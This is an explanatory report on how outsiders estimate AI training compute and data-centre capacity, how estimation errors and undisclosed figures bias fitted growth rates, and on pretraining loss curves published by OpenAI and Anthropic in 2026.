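One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the cooling step. Epoch's staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions.

Data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and their power. The backup often covers a site's full load, but at the largest sites it increasingly covers much less, so Epoch checks the generator figures against other evidence.

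In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of the best available reference figure, and Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is very accurate for AI trend data, but Epoch tuned the model using these reference figures, so errors at new sites may well be larger. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of 2 in either direction.

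Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When staff applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The size of the error made it easy to notice, but a smaller one might have gone unnoticed. The model doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard data centres, because they have no obvious fans outside, even though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

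Epoch's estimates are better supported where it has several sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it collected six estimates of the power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Other people could repeat this work, since anyone can buy the images and many local governments put permits online. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately, and that Epoch publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images. Epoch's series therefore has no obvious public counterpart, as NOAA's has in Scripps's. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database, mostly of American sites, covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

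### Chips sold and chips owned

Sales figures also cover chips in data centres that nobody has located. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI splits the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report among their products, then divides each part by an estimated average price. For Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, Epoch uses the earnings of Google's supplier Broadcom to estimate Google's spending, and production costs to estimate the price per chip.

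The revenue figures are reliable, but the prices are much less certain. If Epoch AI's average price is 10% too high, its chip count will be 9% too low. Epoch AI once found that a bug in its code had set Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended, which lowered the count. It is still most confident in its Nvidia figures, partly because Nvidia has directly disclosed shipments of its two main chip generations. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Large Trainium data centres set a minimum for the count, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

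Epoch launched the sales series in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips alone draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption. Not all of these chips were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million were in operation. New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

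Dividing the chips among owners takes more judgement. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers, but it doesn't give each one's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners explains that staff adjust analysts' estimates of those shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' own capital spending. Analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Had that still been true in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but Epoch itself calls the process "an exercise in reconciliation".

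The sales, ownership and data-centre series also depend on one another. Epoch uses its ownership estimates to guess which chips are in a building, and its data-centre estimates to work out how many chips xAI owns. Agreement between two of the series is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

The biggest owners of chips and the biggest users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, while Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips but use many of them for other purposes. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

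| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | a memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
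| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | company statements and satellite images |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and its parent company has published details of both. Even so, the version of the model in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 and a higher upper bound of 787,000.

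OpenAI probably led DeepMind, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also aren't fully comparable. Epoch counts the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them, but not the chips Microsoft uses in the same way for OpenAI's models. Epoch thinks such choices could change either developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

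### OpenAI's power figures

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, the largest user on its list, starts from three figures that the company published voluntarily. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives OpenAI's year-end power capacity as 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025, and OpenAI's chart labels the 2025 value as an estimate. None of the other four developers has published its power capacity over time. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was using the figures to make a case for the company, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster if only it had more compute* reports that she linked the growth in capacity to growth in revenue.

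OpenAI rounded its capacity figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, which is too coarse for a precise growth rate. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so capacity could have grown by anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024.

To convert 1.9 GW into chips, Epoch first had to decide whether OpenAI's figure covered only IT power or also included cooling and everything else in the building. Epoch gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because that usage is more common and partly because the other reading would give a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The second reason is a little circular, since it uses an expected answer to interpret the evidence. After allowing for rounding and possible errors in OpenAI's number, Epoch arrived at 1.95 GW. It then assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, which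 gave the 1.74 million.

Epoch checked this estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025. At typical rental prices, that would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The main evidence on Anthropic's capacity is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI may well have wanted its rival to look small to investors, so Epoch allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Reported spending suggests a bigger gap, because Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch's possible explanations for the mismatch include cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

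Satellite evidence sets a minimum for Anthropic's chip count. Epoch estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

### Why DeepMind's interval is so wide

Google probably owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, but it doesn't disclose how much of it DeepMind uses. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Epoch then assigns 46% of the running total to DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million.

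That last percentage is the weakest part. Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes business use of DeepMind's Gemini models, as well as chips that Google rents to outside customers such as Anthropic. The other half includes DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with advertising, translation and much else.

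Epoch guesses that DeepMind had 20% to 61% of the first half and 40% to 81% of the second, or 32% to 67% of the whole. Combined with uncertainty about how many chips Google had running, this gives the interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. If Google disclosed that DeepMind's overall share was 46%, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million.

Other clues don't settle the question. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total capacity. If half of the total goes to the cloud business, that training and Gemini's consumer services would leave hardly any capacity for Google's other internal uses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on an accounting category that consists mostly of shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, but Alphabet's category includes salaries, legal costs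 and philanthropy.

Meta presents the same difficulty, because it also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch estimates that Meta's AI lab uses 33% to 81% of the company's running chips, and calls the basis for this estimate "vibe-sy".

### From capacity to a single training run

Even a perfect count of the chips in a building wouldn't identify the developer using them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of that site. xAI built Colossus 1 and trained models there, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the entire site, which need not have changed anything visible from above. Epoch's table of record-holding sites lists Anthropic as the user even in the row for September 2024, so a careless reader could credit Anthropic with capacity that xAI was using at the time. Comparisons between countries have the same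 problem, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers elsewhere can use many of these systems remotely.

Even when the user is known, its chips do several jobs. About half of OpenAI's chips served customers in 2025, and final training runs used only a minority of the rest. Epoch also does not model how often chips sit idle.

The capacity of a single site is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month in late 2025. A month's capacity could also go into one run 23 times as large, or into no final run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. The largest run that Meta disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. A site's capacity can also understate the size of a run, because a developer may spread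 one run over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

A developer's computing capacity limits the size of its training runs, but the limit is very high. If OpenAI had used all its end-of-2025 chips for one 90-day run at 30% of their peak speed, it could have done about 8e27 FLOP, roughly 16 times the largest run in Epoch's database. Such a limit can rule out wild claims about a model's training compute, but it is too high to help choose between plausible ones.

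The same limitation applies to using growth in capacity as evidence of growth in training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and notes that this roughly matches the 4x to 5x annual growth in frontier models' training compute. But Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the match may not have lasted. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its chips to research and development in 2025 than in 2024. If that share keeps falling, its capacity could continue to quadruple each year while its largest training runs grow much more slowly.

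## How missing and estimated figures affect a fitted trend

A large error in one model's figure may have little effect on a growth rate fitted to many models. Errors that seem small can change the rate substantially if they grow over time or if many models share them. Missing figures can also distort the rate, and they are harder to notice because they do not appear on the chart.

### Fitting a growth rate

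Training compute multiplies from year to year, so analysts plot its logarithm, which turns steady multiplication into a straight line. They then look for the line that comes closest to the points, meaning the one that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible:

log10(compute) = a + b × date

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude compute gains each year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year. A slope of 0.699 means growth of 5x a year, because 10^0.699 is about 5. The constant a only sets the height of the line.

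If every figure on the chart is half its true value, each base-10 logarithm is too low by 0.301, so the whole line drops by that amount and keeps its slope. The growth rate can therefore be right even if the figure for every model is wrong. For the same reason, counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation or two hardly affects a trend, provided people do the same for every model.

An error in one model does change the slope, by an amount that depends on the model's date:

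b = sum of (date − average date) × log10(compute) / sum of (date − average date)²

Models near the ends of the period affect the fitted growth rate most. In a hypothetical set of 20 models, one every 73 days over four years, true compute grows by exactly 5x a year, from 1e24 FLOP for the first model to about 4.5e26 for the last. If the estimate for the last model is three times too high, the fitted growth rate rises to 5.4x a year. The same error in a model from the middle of the period raises it to only 5.02x.

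Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of compute growth in frontier models depended on whether it included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which had used an enormous amount of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Frontier compute had grown 4.2x a year since about 2018 without the two programs, but including them lowered the rate to 3.3x because the fitted line then started from a much higher point.

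### Errors that average out

Epoch AI's confidence grades give a 90% range for a single model's figure. If the errors in many figures are independent, meaning that one estimate being too high makes the next no more likely to be too high, they partly cancel. On the log scale, the 90% range for the slope is

± log10(fold error) / √(sum of (date − average date)²)

In the 20-model example, the square root is 5.16. Confident figures have a range of a factor of 3 either way, and the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477. Dividing 0.477 by 5.16 gives 0.093, and 10^0.093 is 1.24. The fitted rate will therefore lie between 5 / 1.24 and 5 × 1.24, or about 4.0 and 6.2, nine times out of ten. The same calculation works for the other grades and for a chart with four times as many models.

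| Grade of every figure | Error in one model | Fitted growth, 20 models | Fitted growth, 80 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 4.0x to 6.2x | 4.5x to 5.6x |
| Likely | 10x | 3.2x to 7.8x | 4.0x to 6.2x |
| Speculative | 31x | 2.6x to 9.7x | 3.6x to 7.0x |

A Speculative figure gives almost no information about its own model, but 20 of them would still be enough to show that compute was at least doubling every year. A longer period also narrows the range. If the 20 Confident models spanned only two years, their range would widen to between 3.3x and 7.7x.

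Trends fitted to real data are less certain than those in the table, partly because models released in the same month can differ in compute by several orders of magnitude. The points would scatter even if every figure were exact. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the part of that period after February 2022, it found 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The later interval includes both a sharp slowdown and a doubling every few months.

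The other reason is that the quality of the figures has changed. Before 2023 many leading figures came from developers, and since then most have been estimates. If the first ten models in the example had exact figures and the last ten had Speculative ones, the range would be 3.1x to 8.0x. That range still reflects only random error, which more models would reduce.

### Errors that tilt the line

Adding more models does not correct an error that drifts with time. Suppose that estimates are correct at the start of the four years but then understate compute by a steadily growing factor, which reaches 3x by the end. The understatement grows by 3^(1/4), or 1.32x, each year, so true growth of 5x a year is measured as 5 / 1.32, or 3.8x. A chart with 2,000 models would give the same 3.8x with a much narrower interval, which would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

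A chart that counted only pretraining could easily understate the training compute of the newest models. If reinforcement learning and other later stages had grown from almost nothing to two-thirds of the total, the chart would be too low by a factor of 3. Without token counts for those stages, outsiders could not tell how large the error had become.

Using the same method for every estimate causes a similar problem. When Epoch tested its estimates from benchmark scores, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They all use the same fitted curves and reference models, so if the curves are out of date, every estimate is too high. Averaging the estimates removes the errors that differ between models but not the error they share.

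A shared error would not affect the fitted rate if analysts had used one method for the whole period, because it would only move the line up or down. Switching methods partway can change the rate. If the first ten models in the example have correct figures and the last ten are all 2.2x too high, the fitted rate is 6.7x. If the last ten are all 2.2x too low, it is 3.7x. These rates don't depend on the number of models. The first case is more likely with estimates based on benchmark scores, which tend to overstate the compute of newer models.

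Some estimates are built on other estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with 1.5e26 FLOP, a figure it labels "Speculative". Its reasoning starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic probably trained with 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and Opus 4 is larger still. Epoch adds that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This is a reasonable way to guess, but any error in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure carries over to the Opus 4 estimate. The method also places Opus 4 roughly where the other models of its generation already are, so the resulting point adds little new evidence about the trend.

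The definition of a frontier model may also distort the slope. Models qualify by their estimated compute, so a model that Epoch has overestimated is more likely to be included than an equally large one that it hasn't. If estimates had always been equally rough, this would raise the whole line without changing its slope. They have become rougher since 2023, so it probably raises the recent end more, though the size of the effect can't be calculated without the true values.

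### Missing not at random

Data are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on the missing value itself, or on something correlated with it. The gaps in the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, by contrast, came from budget cuts and volcanic eruptions, neither of which happened because carbon dioxide was unusually high or low that month. Drawing the curve across those gaps therefore carries little risk.

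AI developers withhold figures mainly for their most valuable closed models, which are probably also their largest. A chart that leaves out models with unknown compute will therefore tend to leave out big ones, and more of them after 2023 than before.

Missing figures can change a fitted slope substantially even when every remaining figure is exact. Suppose each of the 20 release dates has two models, a closed one on the 5x line and an open-weight one with a fifth of its compute. Compute grows by 5x a year in both groups, so a fit to all 40 models gives 5x. If the closed developers stop disclosing compute after two years, their last ten models drop off the chart, and the fit to the remaining 30 gives 3.7x. Both groups are still growing at 5x, but the later part of the chart now contains only the open-weight models, which use less compute.

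Statisticians can often correct for missing data when the absence depends only on something they have recorded. If only some closed models had known figures, an analyst could give those models extra weight to represent the rest, provided the two groups were similar. This method fails when a whole group stops reporting, because the group has no known figures to weight.

Epoch AI had a compute figure for 44 of the 70 notable base models (those that involved a new training run) released in 2023. It concluded that the missing figures had a fairly small effect on its forecasts of how many models will pass various compute thresholds. Since 2010 the number of notable models had grown by 12% a year and the number with known compute by 18% a year. If both trends continued, there would be 155 notable models in 2030, of which 140 would have a known figure.

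That would mean coverage of 90%, up from 63% in 2023. Such a rise is strange to expect when the leading developers have been disclosing less, and it results only from extending a growth rate measured from 2010, when the collection was much sparser. For coverage to rise that much, developers would have to start disclosing more. The forecast may still be good enough for its purpose, since Epoch's high and low scenarios differ by far more.

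### The parameter plateau

In Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reported parameter counts grow rapidly until 2022, then stay near one trillion for three years. Because the chart does not include estimates for missing figures, a reader who saw only this chart might conclude that models had stopped getting bigger.

The chart that flattens leaves out missing values, and HAI warns that the flattening is "likely understating actual growth". HAI's compute chart has no such plateau, mainly because Epoch estimates compute when developers don't report it.

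A comparison in the same chapter suggests that the plateau is too low. According to the chapter's highlights, Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. That puts Grok 4 at almost 2.9 trillion, about three times the plateau. Li's rough estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 is also well above the plateau.

The plateau could still be partly real. Developers have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning and better data, and OpenAI seems to have made GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The flat line also accurately describes the models whose developers still report figures, but it can't show whether the leading closed models have kept growing, which is what most people want to know.

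HAI adds the same caution to its charts of dataset size and training time. The recent models it labels on the dataset chart include Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.6 and Olmo 3. None of the three comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which HAI says withhold figures.

### Components with different gaps

Missing values can also make parts of a calculation disagree with the whole. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed, number of chips and training time to estimate how much each contributed to the growth in training compute.

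| Quantity | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Product, for models with all three known | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

Compute is roughly the product of the three components, so their growth rates should multiply to the growth rate of compute. They multiply to only 3.6x (1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53), against 4.17x for compute. Epoch attributes the gap to "different missingness in each variable". For example, a developer may disclose its chip type but not the number of chips, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models.

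Epoch then took only the models for which it knew all three components, multiplied the components for each model and fitted a line to the products. The result, 4.27x, is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate. This agreement is a good check on the decomposition and supports Epoch's explanation of the shortfall. It can't show what the trend would be with the missing models included, because both estimates leave them out.

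Figures for the remaining factor, utilisation, covered only 22 models. They suggested growth of 1.1x a year, but Epoch left utilisation out because the sample was so small.

A forecast can depend on a component trend fitted to little data. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the training times of 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found growth of 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It combined this with an economic argument that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. The trend reaches that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This four-year interval allows for uncertainty in both trends and in the economics, but not separately for the chance that developers who don't disclose their training times train for longer or shorter than those who do.

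### Costa's audit of 62 systems

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which Fabricio Costa published in August 2026, provides the most direct evidence on who is missing. Costa set out to forecast AI capabilities from training compute, and the paper explains why he found that the public record could not support such a forecast.

Such a forecast needs both a compute figure and a capability measure for the same model. For capability, Costa mostly used the task horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Costa collected 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, and checked which had a compute figure and which had a horizon.

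| | Closed | Open-weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure only | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| METR horizon only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 35 | 62 |

Compute was missing for 19 closed systems, including all those in the sample released in 2026, and horizons were missing for all the open-weight systems. Only seven systems had both figures, and they were released close together in time. Costa fitted a line to those seven but declined to treat it as a stable law, because algorithms, data and testing methods were changing along with compute.

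Costa argues that this missing data is "unlikely to be ignorable", because disclosure depends on whether a model is open, who made it and when. Treating the gaps as random therefore assumes something about developers' behaviour. Costa asks forecasters to state how many systems have both measurements and how they handled the rest.

Costa chose the audit's systems partly for their importance and partly because they had the records that the planned analysis needed, and lists four earlier releases that the sample leaves out. The sample is not a census, so 19 out of 27 is not the rate for closed models in general. Nearly every closed system in it has a METR horizon, which suggests that having one made a system more likely to be included. One person also did all the selecting and grading, without a second coder.

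The compute figures come mostly from Epoch's database, directly or through the website Our World in Data. A closed system counted as having a compute figure may therefore have only an outsider's estimate, and the share of closed systems whose developers disclosed compute is probably lower than 8 in 27. Even so, the difference between closed and open systems is far too large for a few different choices to erase.

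Errors in estimated compute also cause a problem in studies like the one Costa planned. When analysts plot compute against date, random errors in compute make the slope less certain but don't bias it. When they plot capability against compute, the same errors make the fitted line too flat, because compute is on the horizontal axis. With the 20 models from the earlier example, independent errors at the Confident level would flatten the line by about a tenth, and errors at the Speculative level would flatten it by more than half. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that extra compute brings little improvement.

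Costa also found that capability data depend heavily on one source, METR's programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole collection is equivalent to about 1.85 equally represented sources. METR's measurements are valuable, but they share tasks and methods, so they do not amount to 52 independent confirmations.

### The published growth rate

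Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year (90% interval 4x to 6x), or a doubling every 5.2 months. For all notable models, the page's headline figure is 4.4x, but its table of results gives 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, perhaps because only one of them was updated. This gap is small compared with the uncertainties that the interval leaves out.

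Epoch calculated that last interval from the scatter of 428 models around the line, after dropping every model without a compute figure. The interval accounts for independent errors because they add to the scatter. It does not account for drifting errors, shared errors or missing models, which do not show up as scatter. Epoch acknowledges the issue of drifting and shared errors in its list of assumptions: "We assume our estimates are unbiased".

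The largest models show how much depends on that assumption. Epoch's table for this fit ends in September 2025, and its ten largest entries are Grok 4 (5.0e26 FLOP), Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, GLM-4-Plus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2. Only the two Llama figures come from multiplying parameters by tokens. Epoch estimated the other eight from hardware, costs, company statements or test scores. Three models exceed 1e26 FLOP, and two are from xAI.

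The table has no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and it includes neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4, although Epoch has published rough figures for both. GPT-5 might not affect a frontier trend even if Epoch added it. At about 5e25 FLOP, it would be roughly level with the fifth-largest model in the table, and *Trends in AI* describes its trend as covering the top five models. A developer that makes a smaller flagship can drop out of the series, so the line measures growth in the largest training runs and can miss a decision by leading developers to scale down.

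The November 2026 date on the page also makes the trend look more current than it is. Epoch writes that compute among the top five has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth takes 5.7 years, so the series would end in autumn 2025. The update therefore probably added few, if any, frontier models from the past year.

Comparisons between pairs of models show how much the rate after 2023 depends on estimates. They are crude because each uses only two points, but they use Epoch's own figures.

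| From | To | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.5x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.9x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025, at 2.1e26 FLOP | 3.2x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025, at 6.4e25 FLOP | 1.8x |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.2x |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 differ only in the method of estimation. The higher figure is from the table used for the 428-model fit, and the lower one is based on benchmark scores. The last row is the only one with developer-supplied inputs for both models, and it shows growth well below 5x. It may understate growth at the frontier, though, because Meta was catching up with closed developers and Llama 3.1 was probably not the largest model at the time.

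A test Epoch AI published in 2024 supports its estimated growth rate of 4x to 5x a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives a largest model of 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4e25 to 8e25 by that December. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2e25 and 5e25, fall inside those ranges. The GPT-4 match is fairly good evidence because that estimate relies on leaked hardware details, which don't depend on the trend. The Gemini match is weaker because Epoch based that estimate partly on benchmark scores. Most of Epoch's alternative fits for recent frontier models also gave growth of about 4x to 5x a year.

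A rate of 5x is therefore a sound summary for the years up to GPT-4. For later years, an interval of 4x to 6x is too narrow, and the evidence suggests a rate near or below 4x.

Differences in the estimated growth rate compound when the trend is extended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for governments, repeats the 5x figure and takes its compute chart from Epoch, so it isn't a second measurement. It calculates that if the trend continued until 2030, developers could train the most compute-intensive models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today, which is five years of growth at 5x. Growth of 4x a year would give about 1,000 times, 6x about 7,800 times, and the 3.2x rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 roughly 350 times.

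## Loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The growth rate of training compute since 2023 is uncertain because outsiders have to estimate the largest figures. In late 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published trend data they had measured themselves, the *pretraining loss* of their own models. Both had withheld most details of how they train their models for years. Nobody else could have compiled these figures, because measuring the loss requires the *base model*, the version after pretraining and before any later training, and outsiders can't normally use the base versions of either company's leading models.

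### What pretraining loss measures

After pretraining, developers score the model on *held-out* text, which they kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The developer does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

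If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, 0.767, is the loss. Developers also call it *log-perplexity* because it is the logarithm of perplexity, which here is e^0.767, or about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because some of any text is unpredictable.

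### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The table gives some of the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese technology news outlet. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

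| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post published with the curve, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't top out as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage begins. Pachocki concedes that publishing gives competitors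 a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, the same concern OpenAI cited over GPT-4, but he thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs it.

He also ties particular loss values to abilities. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though that range is a guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

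### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two joined straight lines to the loss values, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. The range is wide because the fit has only about a dozen points, very few of them after February 2026.

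The result is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one did. Steady growth in compute should therefore make the curve flatten. For it to steepen, something else has to change, such as the training data, the methods, the pace of compute growth, or how well the test text matches the newer models' training data.

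The slower rate of 0.022 a year averages a drop of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a later period in which the loss hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but OpenAI's next models did not match it.

Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. If the value fell by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's next range, in about two and a half months. At 0.022 a year, it would take about 17 months.

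Cotra wants other companies to publish the same measurement, according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz. Raschka wants the loss plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Plotting it that way would show how much of the fall came from extra compute and how much from better data and methods, but OpenAI would have to disclose the training compute figures it has withheld since GPT-4.

### Anthropic's curve

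Anthropic replied on 4 December with a post by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and says he is "responding in kind". He publishes the curve and argues that loss alone would make a poor limit.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237. Anthropic also published losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026.

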